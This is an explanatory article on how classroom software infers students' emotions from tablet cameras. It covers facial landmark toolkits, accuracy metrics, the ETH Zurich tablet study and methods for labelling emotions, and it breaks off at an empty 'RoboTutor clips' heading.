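# Reading students' emotions through tablet cameras in classrooms: facial inference, privacy and consent

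## What it means for a tablet to read a student's emotions

Some educational software uses a tablet or computer camera to estimate how a student feels while studying. This is a form of *affect inference*. Affect means a person's feelings, from short emotions to longer moods, and the software estimates them mainly from measurements of the face.

Suppose a ten-year-old is adding fractions on a school tablet. She stops writing and her brows draw together. The front camera records it, and some seconds later the software sends the word "confused" to the tutoring program, which offers a hint, or to the teacher's screen, where a symbol changes beside her name. No part of that chain has observed confusion. The camera recorded a movement of the brow, and a furrowed brow, as Yamamoto Ravenor (2023), in *AI-based facial emotion recognition solutions for education*, points out, may mean concentration,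 confusion or anger, or may just be a habit. (The wider dispute over whether faces show feelings is still live, as India New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) illustrates.)

### From the image to the action

To read a student's emotions, a tablet captures an image, measures the face, compares the measurements with past examples, infers a state and then acts on it, for example by giving a hint. *Live Performance and Emotional Analysis of MathSpring Intelligent Tutor System Students* (Gupta, 2020) presents a complete system of this kind, built for MathSpring, a web-based maths tutor for US grades 5 to 10. The system runs on a computer with a webcam rather than a tablet, but it follows the same steps in the same order.

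While the student solves problems, the webcam takes pictures. One program finds the face in each picture and cuts it out. Another marks 68 facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth. The software uses these landmarks to derive 24 numbers describing the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. A small neural network then turns these into a confidence score for each of three *action units*, or coded facial movements: a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose and raised lip corners. Gupta trained the network on a public collection of posed faces whose action units were already known.

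The system first assigns emotions at this step, using pairings that Gupta chose rather than ones the network learned. It pairs a lowered brow with being concerned or stressed, a wrinkled nose with disgust, and raised lip corners with being happy or relaxed. The teacher's live dashboard then shows a matching picture on each student's tile, next to the student's name and recent results, and the teacher decides how to respond.

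Other systems learn to name the feeling itself from examples. The closest case to the imagined fractions lesson is RoboTutor, a tablet app that teaches literacy and numeracy in Swahili. *Semi-Supervised Learning to Perceive Children’s Affective States in a Tablet Tutor* (Agarwal and Mostow, 2020) used recordings of about 30 children aged 6 to 12 in Tanzania, made with the tablets' front cameras. Judges watched ten-second clips and chose the state that fitted best: boredom, confusion, delight, frustration, surprise or neutral. The software learned to reproduce their choice, called the *label*, from measurements of the face, eyes and head. So when such a program outputs "confused", it means roughly that a judge would probably have picked that word. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, with the goal of later having the tutor respond to a child on the spot.

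The inferred state alone does not determine how a tutoring system responds, either. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a tutor that responds to boredom with an easier problem, or with a harder one if the current problem seems too easy.

### Four tasks that people confuse

A camera pointed at a student can serve four different purposes, and people arguing about "facial recognition in schools" often treat them as one.

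Face detection establishes whether a picture contains a face, and where. The other tasks usually depend on it, so its failures can cause errors in them. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor that combines a webcam with a large language model (an AI that writes text). Its facial reading defaults to "neutral" whenever the software finds no face, so a student who has wandered off can be recorded as being in a neutral mood.

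Face recognition identifies a person by extracting the geometry of a face and comparing it with a database of faces and names, as Andrejevic and Selwyn explain in *Facial recognition technology in schools*. Schools use it for campus security and for taking the register. Inferring emotions needs no such database. Andrejevic and Selwyn call scanning expressions to infer moods "facial detection", a term engineers use for finding a face. When Kurtz (2014), in *Computers 'Read' Students' Faces to Measure Engagement*, asked about privacy, the developer Javier Movellan answered that the technology could not yet tell one person from another. That is less reassuring if the student has logged in, because the account already supplies the name. MathSpring, for example, puts the expression picture beside the student's name without recognising anybody's face.

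Attention estimation concerns where students look or how they hold their heads. A screenshot of a Nanjing University lecture hall, reproduced in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), gives a "heads-up rate" of 92.63% for a class with 95 of 159 expected students present. The rate came from room cameras filming university students, and it does not measure emotion. The blogger Ye Kefei objected that a student looking down may be concentrating on a textbook, while another looking up may be letting his mind wander. According to *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the university said on 4 November that its system no longer counts the rate and does not use face recognition in teaching without authorisation.

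Affect inference, the fourth task, is harder than judging attention, even for people. For every clip, the RoboTutor judges decided whether the child was paying attention and which state described the child best. Agarwal and Mostow had expected attention to be easy to judge, since it depends mostly on whether the child is looking at the screen. The child's state proved much harder to judge.

"Engagement" is partly attention and partly feeling, so it is important to check what a given study means by it. In *The Faces of Engagement*, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues filmed 34 undergraduates playing mentally taxing games on an iPad, using a separate webcam behind the tablet. They told their labellers to rate how engaged a student *appeared* and not to guess at the student's mental state, so a still image that caught a blink got the lowest rating. Software trained on such labels reproduces an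 onlooker's impression. The researchers wanted this because they reasoned that teachers act on the same impression.

### Which feelings, and how to describe them

Researchers describe feelings either with named states or with scales. The usual scales are *valence*, how pleasant a feeling is, and *arousal*, how intense it is. Frustration is unpleasant and fairly intense, boredom is unpleasant but not intense, and delight is pleasant and intense. With scales, researchers can avoid some hard choices between words. Agarwal and Mostow's judges had trouble telling frustration from confusion, so the researchers merged the six states into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral, in effect a coarse valence scale. This groups boredom, confusion and frustration together, although a teacher would respond to each differently.

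The best-known list of named states comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose six "basic" emotions are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Decades of research link these to facial expressions, and ready-made software tends to output them. For example, MathBuddy's face reader (2025) can return Ekman's six or neutral, but has no category for confusion or boredom. MathBuddy then reduces the result to positive, neutral or negative, and prompts the tutor to challenge a student in a positive state and motivate one in a negative state.

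For teaching, the more useful list is the *learning-centred states*: engagement, boredom, confusion, frustration, delight and curiosity. D’Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, a handbook chapter, explain why. Confusion signals a problem with the student's knowledge, boredom a problem with stimulation, and frustration an obstacle that the student can't easily get past. Each points to something a tutor could change. (Psychologists disagree over whether confusion is an emotion at all, which is why D'Mello and Jensen prefer the looser term "affective state".)

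D'Mello's *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (2013) pooled 24 studies of 1,740 students in five countries, from middle school to adulthood, to compare how often different states occur. The students used tutoring programs, educational games, simulations and simpler software while they or observers recorded which of 14 states occurred. The meta-analysis scored each state's frequency against the others on a standardised scale, where a positive number means more common than the rest. Engagement was by far the most common, at 2.5. Anger, disgust, sadness, fear and surprise, five of Ekman's six emotions, were consistently infrequent. Happiness, the sixth, was near the middle (−0.13), as were boredom (0.19), confusion (0.12) and curiosity (−0.10), and all four varied a lot between studies.

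So a detector limited to the basic emotions would have little to detect during most of a study session. But delight, a standard member of the learning-centred list, was also infrequent. So was anxiety, although *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) cites the same analysis as evidence that anxiety is frequent. The results varied more with who judged the emotions and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory than with the use of advanced technology. The students were of middle-school age or older, so the figures can't be carried over to six-year-olds using tablets.

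The research linking facial expressions to feelings mostly concerns the basic emotions, and Bosch and colleagues called it "an entirely open question" whether comparable links exist for learning-centred emotions.

### AUC, kappa and base rate

*AUC* measures how well a detector ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose the software scores five clips for confusion. The two that observers labelled "confused" score 0.9 and 0.5, and the other three score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a confused clip with an unconfused one, and the confused clip scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detectors that Bosch and colleagues tested in a US school computer lab ranged from 0.61 for boredom to 0.87 for delight.

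*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each call 20 of 100 clips "confused" and 80 "not confused", and they agree on 84. That sounds impressive, but judges who handed out those labels at random would agree on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

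Whitehill and colleagues' labellers agreed more when telling low engagement from high (kappa 0.96) than when telling four levels apart (kappa 0.56). A kappa of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. Much of what looks like a technical limit on the software starts with people judging the same face differently.

The *base rate* is how often a state occurs. If 5 clips in 100 show confusion, a program that always outputs "not confused" is 95% accurate but never detects confusion. A detector that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95 gets 80% of each group right, yet only 4 of its 23 alarms are correct. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate.

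Researchers often change the base rate on purpose. Agarwal and Mostow expected "neutral" to far outnumber the other states, so they picked 285 of their roughly 345 clips from moments when some visual measurement was unusually high or low, and 60 at random. This gives a classifier more to learn from, but the mix of states in the clips differs from the mix in an ordinary session with the tablet.

### From sensor chairs to tablets

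Rosalind Picard named affective computing in 1997 and defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions. *VAD-Net* (2025) traces the idea that computers should recognise their users' emotions further back, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

The early experiments on learners needed a lot of equipment. Bosch and colleagues recount that in 2005 Kapoor and Picard combined head nods, head shakes and smiles with readings from a pressure-sensitive chair, and distinguished interested from uninterested students with 87% accuracy, against 52% by chance. Two years later Kapoor's team added a pressure-sensitive mouse and a skin-conductance sensor to predict when users would report frustration, with 79% accuracy against 58% by chance. Both results came from the laboratory. In 2009 Arroyo and colleagues recorded faces, posture, skin conductance and mouse movements from high-school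 maths students and from college students training to teach maths, but they had only 20 to 36 data points per model and no separate test set, so the models' good fit may not hold for new students.

Tutoring systems that acted on the emotions they inferred appeared around the same period. Affective AutoTutor, which D'Mello and Jensen describe, taught subjects such as physics through typed conversation. It checked the student's facial features, body movement and pattern of answers for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and adjusted its remarks and its animated face in response.

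Pressure chairs and skin sensors were never going to spread through ordinary schools, so researchers turned to the cameras that computers already had. Camera-based engagement measures were slow to reach classrooms, and Kurtz found them "rare to nonexistent" in American schools in 2014. Movellan thought the technology was ready for classrooms, based on a focus group in which software had classified the expressions of 35 football fans watching the Super Bowl. The RoboTutor recordings, from 2016 and 2017, are unusual because they come from a tablet's own camera during children's normal use, indoors and out, with friends and hands getting in the way. Most systems still target online platforms or laboratories, not physical classrooms, according to *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026).

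### The case for building it

Proponents take as their model good teachers, who slow down or try another explanation when they see puzzled faces, often before anyone raises a hand. A tutoring program typically doesn't adjust until a student gives a wrong answer. Boote, Agarwal and Mostow (2021), in *Early Prediction of Children’s Disengagement in a Tablet Tutor Using Visual Features*, wanted a tablet to detect early signs of disengagement in time to stop a child from giving up on an activity. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that the technology could also show a teacher in a remote lesson how the class is responding, and help the makers of an educational video find and fix the passage where viewers lose interest.

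Questionnaires about students' emotions interrupt their work and give only occasional readings. The answers are also biased, because some students think it is cool to say they are bored and others find it embarrassing. A camera, which most devices already include, can record students' faces continuously.

Language-model tutors have revived the argument, because they have very little information about a student who types nothing. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) converted facial movements into phrases such as "slightly knits eyebrows" and inserted them into the instructions for tutors running on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human raters found the resulting replies more responsive to the student's expression and no less clear. However, the "student" was another language model, paired with videos of people imitating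 expressions on request. The experiment supports the claim that a tutor can use facial information, but it did not test whether real pupils' faces supply the right information or whether anyone learns more.

Software can estimate feelings without a camera, from clicks, pauses and quiz attempts, so the proponents' contrast between a teacher who sees students' feelings and a program that can't is also a bit too stark. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study by Hutt and colleagues of 69,174 students who used an online maths platform in their regular classes. Twenty-two kinds of activity predicted the feelings that students reported, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bosch and colleagues argue that a face-based detector should carry over more easily from one learning program to another, because it doesn't depend on what there is to click. Hutt's team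 narrowed that advantage somewhat by using only generic actions, such as pausing a video, and their models for algebra students also worked for geometry students on the same platform.

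## How a tablet camera captures and measures a face

A tablet often lies flat on the desk because that is comfortable for writing with a stylus. Its front camera then points at the ceiling, whereas a laptop's points at the person using it. The student's face appears at the edge of the picture, skewed and partly outside the frame.

Suppose a student's face is 30 cm above the desk, and the camera, at the far edge of the tablet, is 25 cm further forward. Her face is then about 40 degrees off the camera's centre line (tan 40° ≈ 25/30). A camera that covers 35 degrees on each side of that line would miss the middle of her face. Her forehead tips forward as she writes and may stay in the picture while her mouth falls outside it. When she sits back to look at the board, the camera films the underside of her chin.

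Classrooms make it harder for a tablet camera to measure a face. A camera that points upwards may have the ceiling lights in view, which can make the face look dark. Children rest their chins on their hands and cover their mouths, as they did in the RoboTutor recordings, and their neighbours lean in. According to *ARFaceTrackingConfiguration*, a page in Apple's developer guide, the company's software detects faces up to three metres from the front camera, a range that includes several other children in most classrooms.

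The tablet may also skip some pictures because it has to run the lesson at the same time, so their timing can be uneven. Suppose a student's head moves 10 mm between two analysed pictures. If the pictures are a thirtieth of a second apart, the head is moving at 300 mm a second. If the tablet skipped a picture in between, the true speed is 150 mm a second, and a program that assumes a steady 30 pictures a second will calculate double that.

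### Finding the face and its landmarks

OpenFace, a free toolkit widely used in research, is a good example of how the measuring works because its developers have published both the method and the code. Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues describe the steps in *OpenFace 2.0*. A neural network first finds the face and draws a box around it. (The previous version's detector couldn't find faces in profile or behind heavy obstructions.) In a video, the program starts each new search from where it found the face in the previous frame, and runs the face detector again only if a small checking network detects that the program has lost the face.

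The program then locates 68 landmarks, which trace the jaw, brows, nose, eyes and lips. For each landmark, such as the left corner of the mouth, a small neural network scores how closely nearby pixels resemble it. The program looks for positions that score well and together fit a separate model of the shapes faces can take.

This method returns all 68 points even if a hand covers the mouth, because the shape model supplies likely positions for points the camera can't capture. Mouth coordinates therefore don't prove that the mouth was visible. The program gives each picture's landmarks a confidence score from 0 to 1, and careful researchers discard landmarks with low scores. Baltrušaitis and colleagues got the best results with faces at least 100 pixels wide from ear to ear.

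OpenFace's *Output Format*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, prints the measurements from a short sample video, which makes it possible to do the arithmetic on a real face. In the first picture the outer corners of the eyes are about 51 pixels apart. Researchers usually state landmark error as a percentage of this distance. Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, a rebuilt version of the toolkit, report average errors of 5.2% for version 2.0 and 2.9% for their own on a standard set of photographs. On the sample face, that would be 2.7 pixels and 1.5 pixels. The gap between the lips in the same picture is 1.3 pixels, so the typical error is larger than the thing to be measured. (An error that stays the same from one picture to the next does less harm, since the software can still track the change.)

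### The mouth aspect ratio

One simple use of landmarks is to measure how far the mouth is open. The gap in pixels is not enough, because it grows when the student leans towards the camera. The *mouth aspect ratio* divides the gap by the width of the mouth. One common version uses the eight landmarks on the inner edges of the lips:

MAR = (a + b + c) / (3 × w)

Here a, b and c are the distances between the upper and lower lip at three places, and w is the distance between the corners. In the first picture of the OpenFace sample, the three gaps are 1.35, 1.32 and 1.31 pixels and the width is 29.2 pixels:

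(1.35 + 1.32 + 1.31) / (3 × 29.2) ≈ 0.05

The mouth is almost closed. A yawn might open the gaps to 15, 18 and 15 pixels and narrow the mouth to 24 pixels, which gives 48/72, or 0.67. If the student then moves close enough to the camera to double every measurement, the ratio is still 0.67.

The ratio is less reliable when the camera sees the face at an angle. If the face tilts 45 degrees up or down relative to the camera, the vertical gaps shrink to about 71% of their true length in the picture while the width stays the same, so the yawn scores 0.47. If the head turns 45 degrees sideways, the width shrinks instead and the same yawn scores 0.94. Both figures treat the mouth as flat, which is accurate enough here. A threshold that works for a laptop camera can therefore miss yawns when a tablet lies on the desk. Programs also use different landmarks and divisors, so a threshold from one may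 be meaningless in another.

### Head pose, gaze and blinks

The program can calculate *head pose*, the position and rotation of the head, from the same landmarks. It finds the pose at which a three-dimensional model of the face best matches the landmarks in the picture. Baltrušaitis and colleagues found average errors of 2.6 and 3.2 degrees on two test collections. In the first picture of the sample video, the head is 42 cm from the camera and tilted by 3 degrees.

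Gaze is harder to measure. OpenFace 2.0 locates the eyelids, iris and pupil, and treats the eyeball as a sphere. It traces a line from the camera through the pupil to the sphere's surface, then estimates gaze as the direction from the sphere's centre to that point. On pictures of people using laptops in everyday settings, the average error was 9.1 degrees, which is more than 6 cm on a screen 40 cm away. This accuracy may be enough to tell whether a student is looking at the tablet or at a friend, but not which of two neighbouring fractions she is reading.

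Hu and colleagues report an error of only 2.6 degrees for OpenFace 3.0 on the same collection, or less than 2 cm at that distance. But the comparison favors the new version, because they used this collection in training, while Baltrušaitis and colleagues deliberately tested on one they had not trained on. On another collection, with people facing in all directions, OpenFace 3.0 had an error of 10.6 degrees.

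For blinks, a program can use an eye aspect ratio that works like the one for the mouth: the average gap between the eyelids, divided by the width of the eye. For one eye in the first sample picture, that is

(4.38 + 4.20) / (2 × 15.1) ≈ 0.28

When the eye closes, the ratio falls towards zero. A blink often lasts less than a fifth of a second, so a program that analyses only four or five pictures a second can miss it. A student who looks down at her work also lowers her eyelids, and a program that uses a simple threshold may count that as a long blink.

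### Action units

Landmarks give positions, but many facial movements also change the skin between the landmarks, for example by wrinkling the nose. To detect action units, OpenFace 2.0 rotates and scales the face to a standard image of 112 by 112 pixels, describes the pattern of edges in it, and adds the shape of the landmarks. Simple classifiers then estimate which of 18 action units are present, such as a lowered brow, a raised cheek, a pulled-up lip corner, a dropped jaw or a blink.

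Faces differ at rest, and one person's relaxed brow can look like another's frown. The program therefore takes the median of each person's measurements over the video and subtracts it from the measurements in each picture. The documentation warns that action units are most accurate in videos where the person shows a range of expressions. If a boy frowns at his worksheet for the whole recording, the frown becomes his baseline and the program may not detect it. At the start of a lesson, a live tutor has too little video to establish a baseline for the student's face.

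Measurements are much more accurate for some facial movements than for others. Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared the estimated intensities with those human coders had assigned to a public collection of videos. The correlation was 0.85 for pulled-up lip corners and 0.70 for a lowered brow, but only 0.39 for turned-down lip corners and 0.22 for stretched lips. A program that relies on these estimates will be better at detecting a smile than a slight downturn of the mouth. The furrowed brow of the girl adding fractions is among the easier movements to measure, at least when the camera can see it clearly.

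### What OpenFace outputs

For every picture, OpenFace writes a row of numbers giving the time, the confidence score, whether the tracking succeeded, the direction of gaze, the position and rotation of the head, the landmarks, and the action units. It rates the intensity of 17 action units from 0 to 5 and marks 18 as present or absent, but version 2.0 does not output an emotion.

The measurements can change abruptly from one row to the next. In the first four rows of the sample video, which cover 0.12 seconds, the lowered brow is marked absent, present, absent and present, while its intensity stays at 0. In the fourth row the program marks a blink, yet the eye aspect ratio calculated from its own landmarks, which should fall when an eye closes, is slightly higher than in the first row (0.30 against 0.28). A single frame is therefore weak evidence of a movement and even weaker evidence of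 a feeling, so researchers usually summarise several seconds of video before inferring anything.

Software can also mix up children who appear in the same video. OpenFace has a mode for videos with several people that gives each face a number, but a face may not keep its number from one frame to the next, especially in long videos. If two children share a tablet, one child's yawn could end up in the other's record. Face recognition could prevent this, but then a system meant only to estimate feelings would also identify children.

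### The ETH Zurich study

*Image Reconstruction of Tablet Front Camera Recordings in Educational Settings* (2020), by Wampfler, Emch and colleagues at ETH Zurich, reports the most direct test of the flat-tablet problem. The researchers recorded 88 university students in a laboratory as they solved maths problems on a tablet and, separately, looked at pictures meant to stir emotions. A small, cheap mirror on the tablet brought more of the face into the front camera's view. A strip of the face was still missing, so the researchers filled it in with a neural network. They also recorded with an external camera for comparison.

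On the maths tasks, mean landmark confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.90. However, confidence is the software's estimate of how well the landmarks fit, and a neural network that fills gaps is good at producing something that looks like a face but can't recover a movement the camera never recorded. If the missing strip contained a tightened lip, the network could replace it with an ordinary one, and the landmark software might fit its points to the result with high confidence.

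The comparison with the external camera is better evidence, because it checks whether the reconstructed pictures are useful for inferring feelings. The researchers trained models to tell high from low valence and high from low arousal, with these results on the maths tasks:

| AUC on maths tasks | Tablet with mirror | External camera |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.58 |

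Predictions of valence from the tablet camera were nearly as good as those from the external camera, but predictions of arousal were barely better than chance. The tablet's poor view can't be the main reason, since arousal predictions from the external camera were little better. Either the students' faces showed few signs of how intensely they felt during maths, or the measurements and models missed those signs.

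Head movement ranked above facial movements among the most useful features for valence. This suits a tablet, because the software can estimate head pose when the mouth is hard to measure. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a student who is writing out a solution probably moves her head differently from one who is stuck. The model may have detected how the work was going and only indirectly how the student felt. That could still be useful to a tutoring program, but the program could get much of the same information without a camera, from the answers it already has.

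The study's AUC of 0.73 doesn't show how well the system would work in a primary school, because all the participants were adults. Children have smaller faces and may fidget more, lean on the desk or move the tablet. The study also took place in a laboratory, without the neighbouring students and changing light of a classroom.

The researchers also left out the middle ratings, from 4 to 6 on a nine-point scale, so the models only had to separate clearly high ratings from clearly low ones. This is a reasonable way to test whether the recordings contain any signal, but a system used in a lesson would also have to handle the moments when a student feels nothing in particular, which may well be the majority. Including the middle ratings would almost certainly have made the task harder.

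Processing took about 215 milliseconds a picture on a desktop computer with a graphics card, so ten minutes of video at 30 pictures a second would take more than an hour. The method was suitable for analysing recordings afterwards, but a school tablet of the time could hardly have run it during a lesson.

### What newer tablets change

App developers no longer have to build the measuring software themselves. Apple includes face tracking in its development tools, and Google offers a free toolkit called MediaPipe for Android, Apple devices and web browsers. Google's *Face Landmarker* describes three models that run in sequence. The first finds the face, the second places 478 landmarks in three dimensions, and the third turns these into 52 scores for facial movements. Apple's *ARFaceAnchor* lists what an iPad app receives, including a three-dimensional mesh that follows the shape of the face.

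| Toolkit | Shape of the face | Facial movements | Head and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 68 landmarks | 17 intensities (0 to 5), 18 marked present or absent | Head position and rotation, gaze direction |
| Google | 478 landmarks | 52 scores (0 to 1) | Head position and rotation |
| Apple | 3D mesh | 52 scores (0 to 1) | Head position and rotation, position of each eye, estimated gaze point |

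Some scores have names that sound like emotions. Apple's *ARFaceAnchor.BlendShapeLocation*, which lists all 52, includes "mouthSmileLeft" and "mouthFrownLeft", but these only measure how far the left corner of the mouth has moved up or down. Apple suggests using the scores to animate cartoon characters, which doesn't require knowing whether the person smiling is happy. If an app displays "delighted" based on these scores, that interpretation comes from the app, not from Apple's measurements.

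These toolkits have largely removed the need for special hardware. Before iPadOS 14, Apple's face tracking required a front camera that measures depth. It now also works on devices without one if they have Apple's Neural Engine, a part of the chip designed to run neural networks. MediaPipe needs only an ordinary camera. Google's *MediaPipe Face Mesh* describes an older version as tracking 468 landmarks in real time on mobile devices.

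Speed is much less of an obstacle than the ETH Zurich system's 215 milliseconds would imply. Apple said in a developer presentation that the mesh and the movement scores update 60 times a second. Hu and colleagues found that, on a powerful desktop processor without a graphics card, OpenFace 3.0 took 38 milliseconds a picture and version 2.0 took 75. Even earlier, Baltrušaitis and colleagues found landmarks in 20 pictures a second on more modest hardware, a Surface Pro 3, which is a Microsoft tablet that doubles as a laptop. None of these programs fills in missing parts of a face as the Zurich system did, so their times are not directly comparable with its time.

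Even a fast tablet can fall behind when it is busy. MediaPipe's live mode then drops frames to keep its results current, while its video mode processes every frame in order. Dropping frames makes sense for tutoring software meant to react to a frown, but it leaves uneven intervals between frames, which distort measurements of speed and hide blinks unless the app uses the time recorded for each frame.

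MediaPipe looks for one face unless the developer asks for more. This keeps the output simple, but the app may track the wrong face. If the student leaves and a neighbour leans in, it may continue with the neighbour. Google also warns that a mirrored image swaps the scores for the two sides of the face, so an app that used a mirror like the one in Zurich would have to flip the image back before measuring the face.

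Better hardware helps less with the angle. Apple began fitting ultra-wide cameras to the front of iPads in 2021, and a wider lens can capture a mouth that would otherwise be out of frame. It also spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene, so fewer of them cover the face, and more of the neighbouring students may appear. The camera still points up at the face from the desk. A stand that tilts the tablet towards the student would improve the view more, but would make writing somewhat less comfortable.

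Newer software seems to handle turned faces better. Hu and colleagues sorted photographs by the angle of the face and had OpenFace 3.0 choose among eight emotions. It was right for 60.2% of faces within 15 degrees of the front and 58.6% of those turned by more than 45 degrees, while a specialised competitor's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.4%. Even with a frontal view, OpenFace 3.0 was wrong about two times in five. The test also did not measure how well it handles faces cut in half by the edge of the picture.

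Unlike version 2.0, which stopped at movements, OpenFace 3.0 also outputs emotions. Its eight categories are Ekman's six basic emotions, contempt and neutral, so it has none for boredom or confusion. In *AFFDEX 2.0*, Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2025) describe commercial software from Affectiva that directly outputs confusion and a measure of attention, along with the basic emotions. They trained it on recordings of thousands of people from different demographic groups. The Zurich team had found Affectiva's earlier software inadequate for their tablet recordings, and it is unclear whether the new version works better on a face filmed from a desk.

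## How a child's expression is given an emotion label

To train an emotion detector, developers collect many short video clips, reduce each one to measurements of the face, and attach a label such as "confused". The training program adjusts the detector until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then run the detector on clips they left out of training, and its accuracy is the share of those clips where its output matches the label. The developers never compare the output with what the child felt, because nobody has a record of that.

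Suppose observers label 100 clips and mistake concentration for frustration in 15 of them, always because the child is scowling. A detector that learns to call scowling children frustrated will repeat all 15 mistakes and score 100%. One that correctly identified the concentration would score 85%. Labelling more clips doesn't help if the observers keep making the same mistake. (Random slips do less damage, because they contain no pattern to learn.)

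In the *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, a guide for classroom observers, Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo write that a gold standard for feelings is "impossible to obtain". They point out that every sensor-based detector ultimately relies on students' own reports, classroom observers, or people labelling video.

### Asking the student

Students know about feelings that don't show on their faces, so a boy who hides his frustration from his classmates may still report it to a computer. But Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues note in *Says Who?* that some students give whatever answer gets rid of the question, and others don't understand their own state well enough to report it. Naming a feeling can also change the body's response to it.

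Self-report is probably weakest with the youngest children. According to Ocumpaugh and colleagues, they can tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones reasonably well but don't yet divide feelings into the categories adults use. A six-year-old who picks "frustrated" over "confused" may mainly be showing how well she knows the words.

Researchers can avoid interrupting the lesson by showing students a video of themselves afterwards, but then they depend on the students' memory. Zambrano and colleagues mention one case in which students found this method so uncomfortable that the researchers abandoned it.

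### Observing the class

BROMP is a widely used method for labelling behaviour and feelings during a lesson. The observer carries a phone with an app that lists the students in a fixed order. According to the University of Pennsylvania, this keeps the observer from favouring the more interesting parts of the room. For each student, the observer has up to 20 seconds to record the first behaviour and the first affective state seen. The usual states are boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration. A "?" covers anything else, including cases where the observer can't decide. The app stores the time of each entry, so researchers can match the entry with video or the student's clicks.

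Observers stand diagonally behind the student, use side glances and try to look bored. If a student notices, they discard the observation.

Observers judge from everything they can see and hear, including the student's face, posture, speech, on-screen work and dealings with other people. Ocumpaugh and colleagues found that observers agree much less when they concentrate on particular cues. A concentrating student may scowl, a frustrated one may smile, and a yawn may only mean a late night, so observers also look at what happens before and after. This context improves the labels but makes them harder for a camera-based detector to reproduce. Bosch and colleagues, for example, trained face-based detectors on BROMP labels, which were based partly on evidence the detectors did not have.

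To qualify, an observer must reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer, for behaviour and for feelings separately. The calculation leaves out observations that either person marked "?", so it measures agreement only on cases both found clear enough to label. Ocumpaugh and colleagues concede that any such threshold is arbitrary. They argue that many imperfect labels can be more reliable in aggregate than a few excellent ones, which is true as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

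BROMP also leaves long gaps. With 25 students and 20 seconds for each, more than eight minutes pass before the observer returns to the same child.

In *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect*, Liu, Gurung and colleagues tested whether the presence of observers changes students' emotions and behaviour. They compared US middle-school students on days with and without BROMP observers, estimating the students' states from their activity on an online maths platform. With observers present, estimated frustration averaged 0.4% instead of 0.8%, and the typical student's rate of off-task behaviour was 27% instead of 30%. Concentration rose slightly, but only with marginal significance. The differences are small, and the days compared came from different parts of the school year. Because the estimates came from clicks, the students seem to have worked differently and not just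 looked more studious, although Liu and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### When students and observers disagree

Zambrano and colleagues collected both kinds of label for 124 US middle-school students playing *Crystal Island*, a science game about a disease outbreak. BROMP observers made 1,716 observations. A character in the game also texted the students from time to time to ask how they felt, which produced 547 reports.

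| State | Share of observers' labels | Share of students' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating or focused | over 80% | 28.9% |
| Bored | about 5% | 31.7% |

Most of the game's questions came at milestones, while the observers went round the class continuously, so the two methods sampled different moments. Timing alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in boredom. A student can work steadily while bored, so an observer could accurately record concentration when the student accurately reports boredom.

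The researchers trained one set of detectors on the students' reports and another on the observers' labels, using records of play instead of camera footage. They ran both sets on almost 16,000 twenty-second stretches of the game. The outputs of the two boredom detectors had a correlation of only 0.09. The best match, between self-reported happiness and observer-labeled delight, had a correlation of 0.24.

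Yet both boredom detectors seem to have measured something real. Students with higher boredom scores from the detector trained on observers' labels learned less (a correlation of −0.39). Those with higher scores from the detector trained on self-reports had less confidence in their own ability (−0.29). Both detectors gave higher scores to students who were less interested in the material. A school that buys a "boredom detector" would therefore get a rather different product depending on whose labels the developer used.

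### Labelling video afterwards

Judges who label video can pause and replay it, and several of them can label the same moment without crowding a classroom. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) describes the Human Expert Labeling Process (HELP). Judges receive the video, the sound and a recording of the student's screen. They follow one student continuously and start a new label when the student's state changes, so the labels don't have BROMP's eight-minute gaps.

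HELP's developers also wanted to remove the effect of having an observer in the room. Khan and colleagues object that the developers never showed that this improved the labels, and a camera can change behaviour too. Judges watching the video may also miss what happened off camera. If a classmate's insult upset a girl, a BROMP observer in the room may know to skip her, while a judge may label her as frustrated with the maths.

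Replaying a video doesn't make feelings as easy to judge as behaviour. For *OPEN* (2025), a collection of videos of older adults in online rehabilitation lessons, three judges used a method similar to HELP. Their kappa was 0.83 for whether a person was on task and 0.71 for how the person felt. (They also had more options for feelings, five against three, which gives more room for disagreement.)

### The RoboTutor clips

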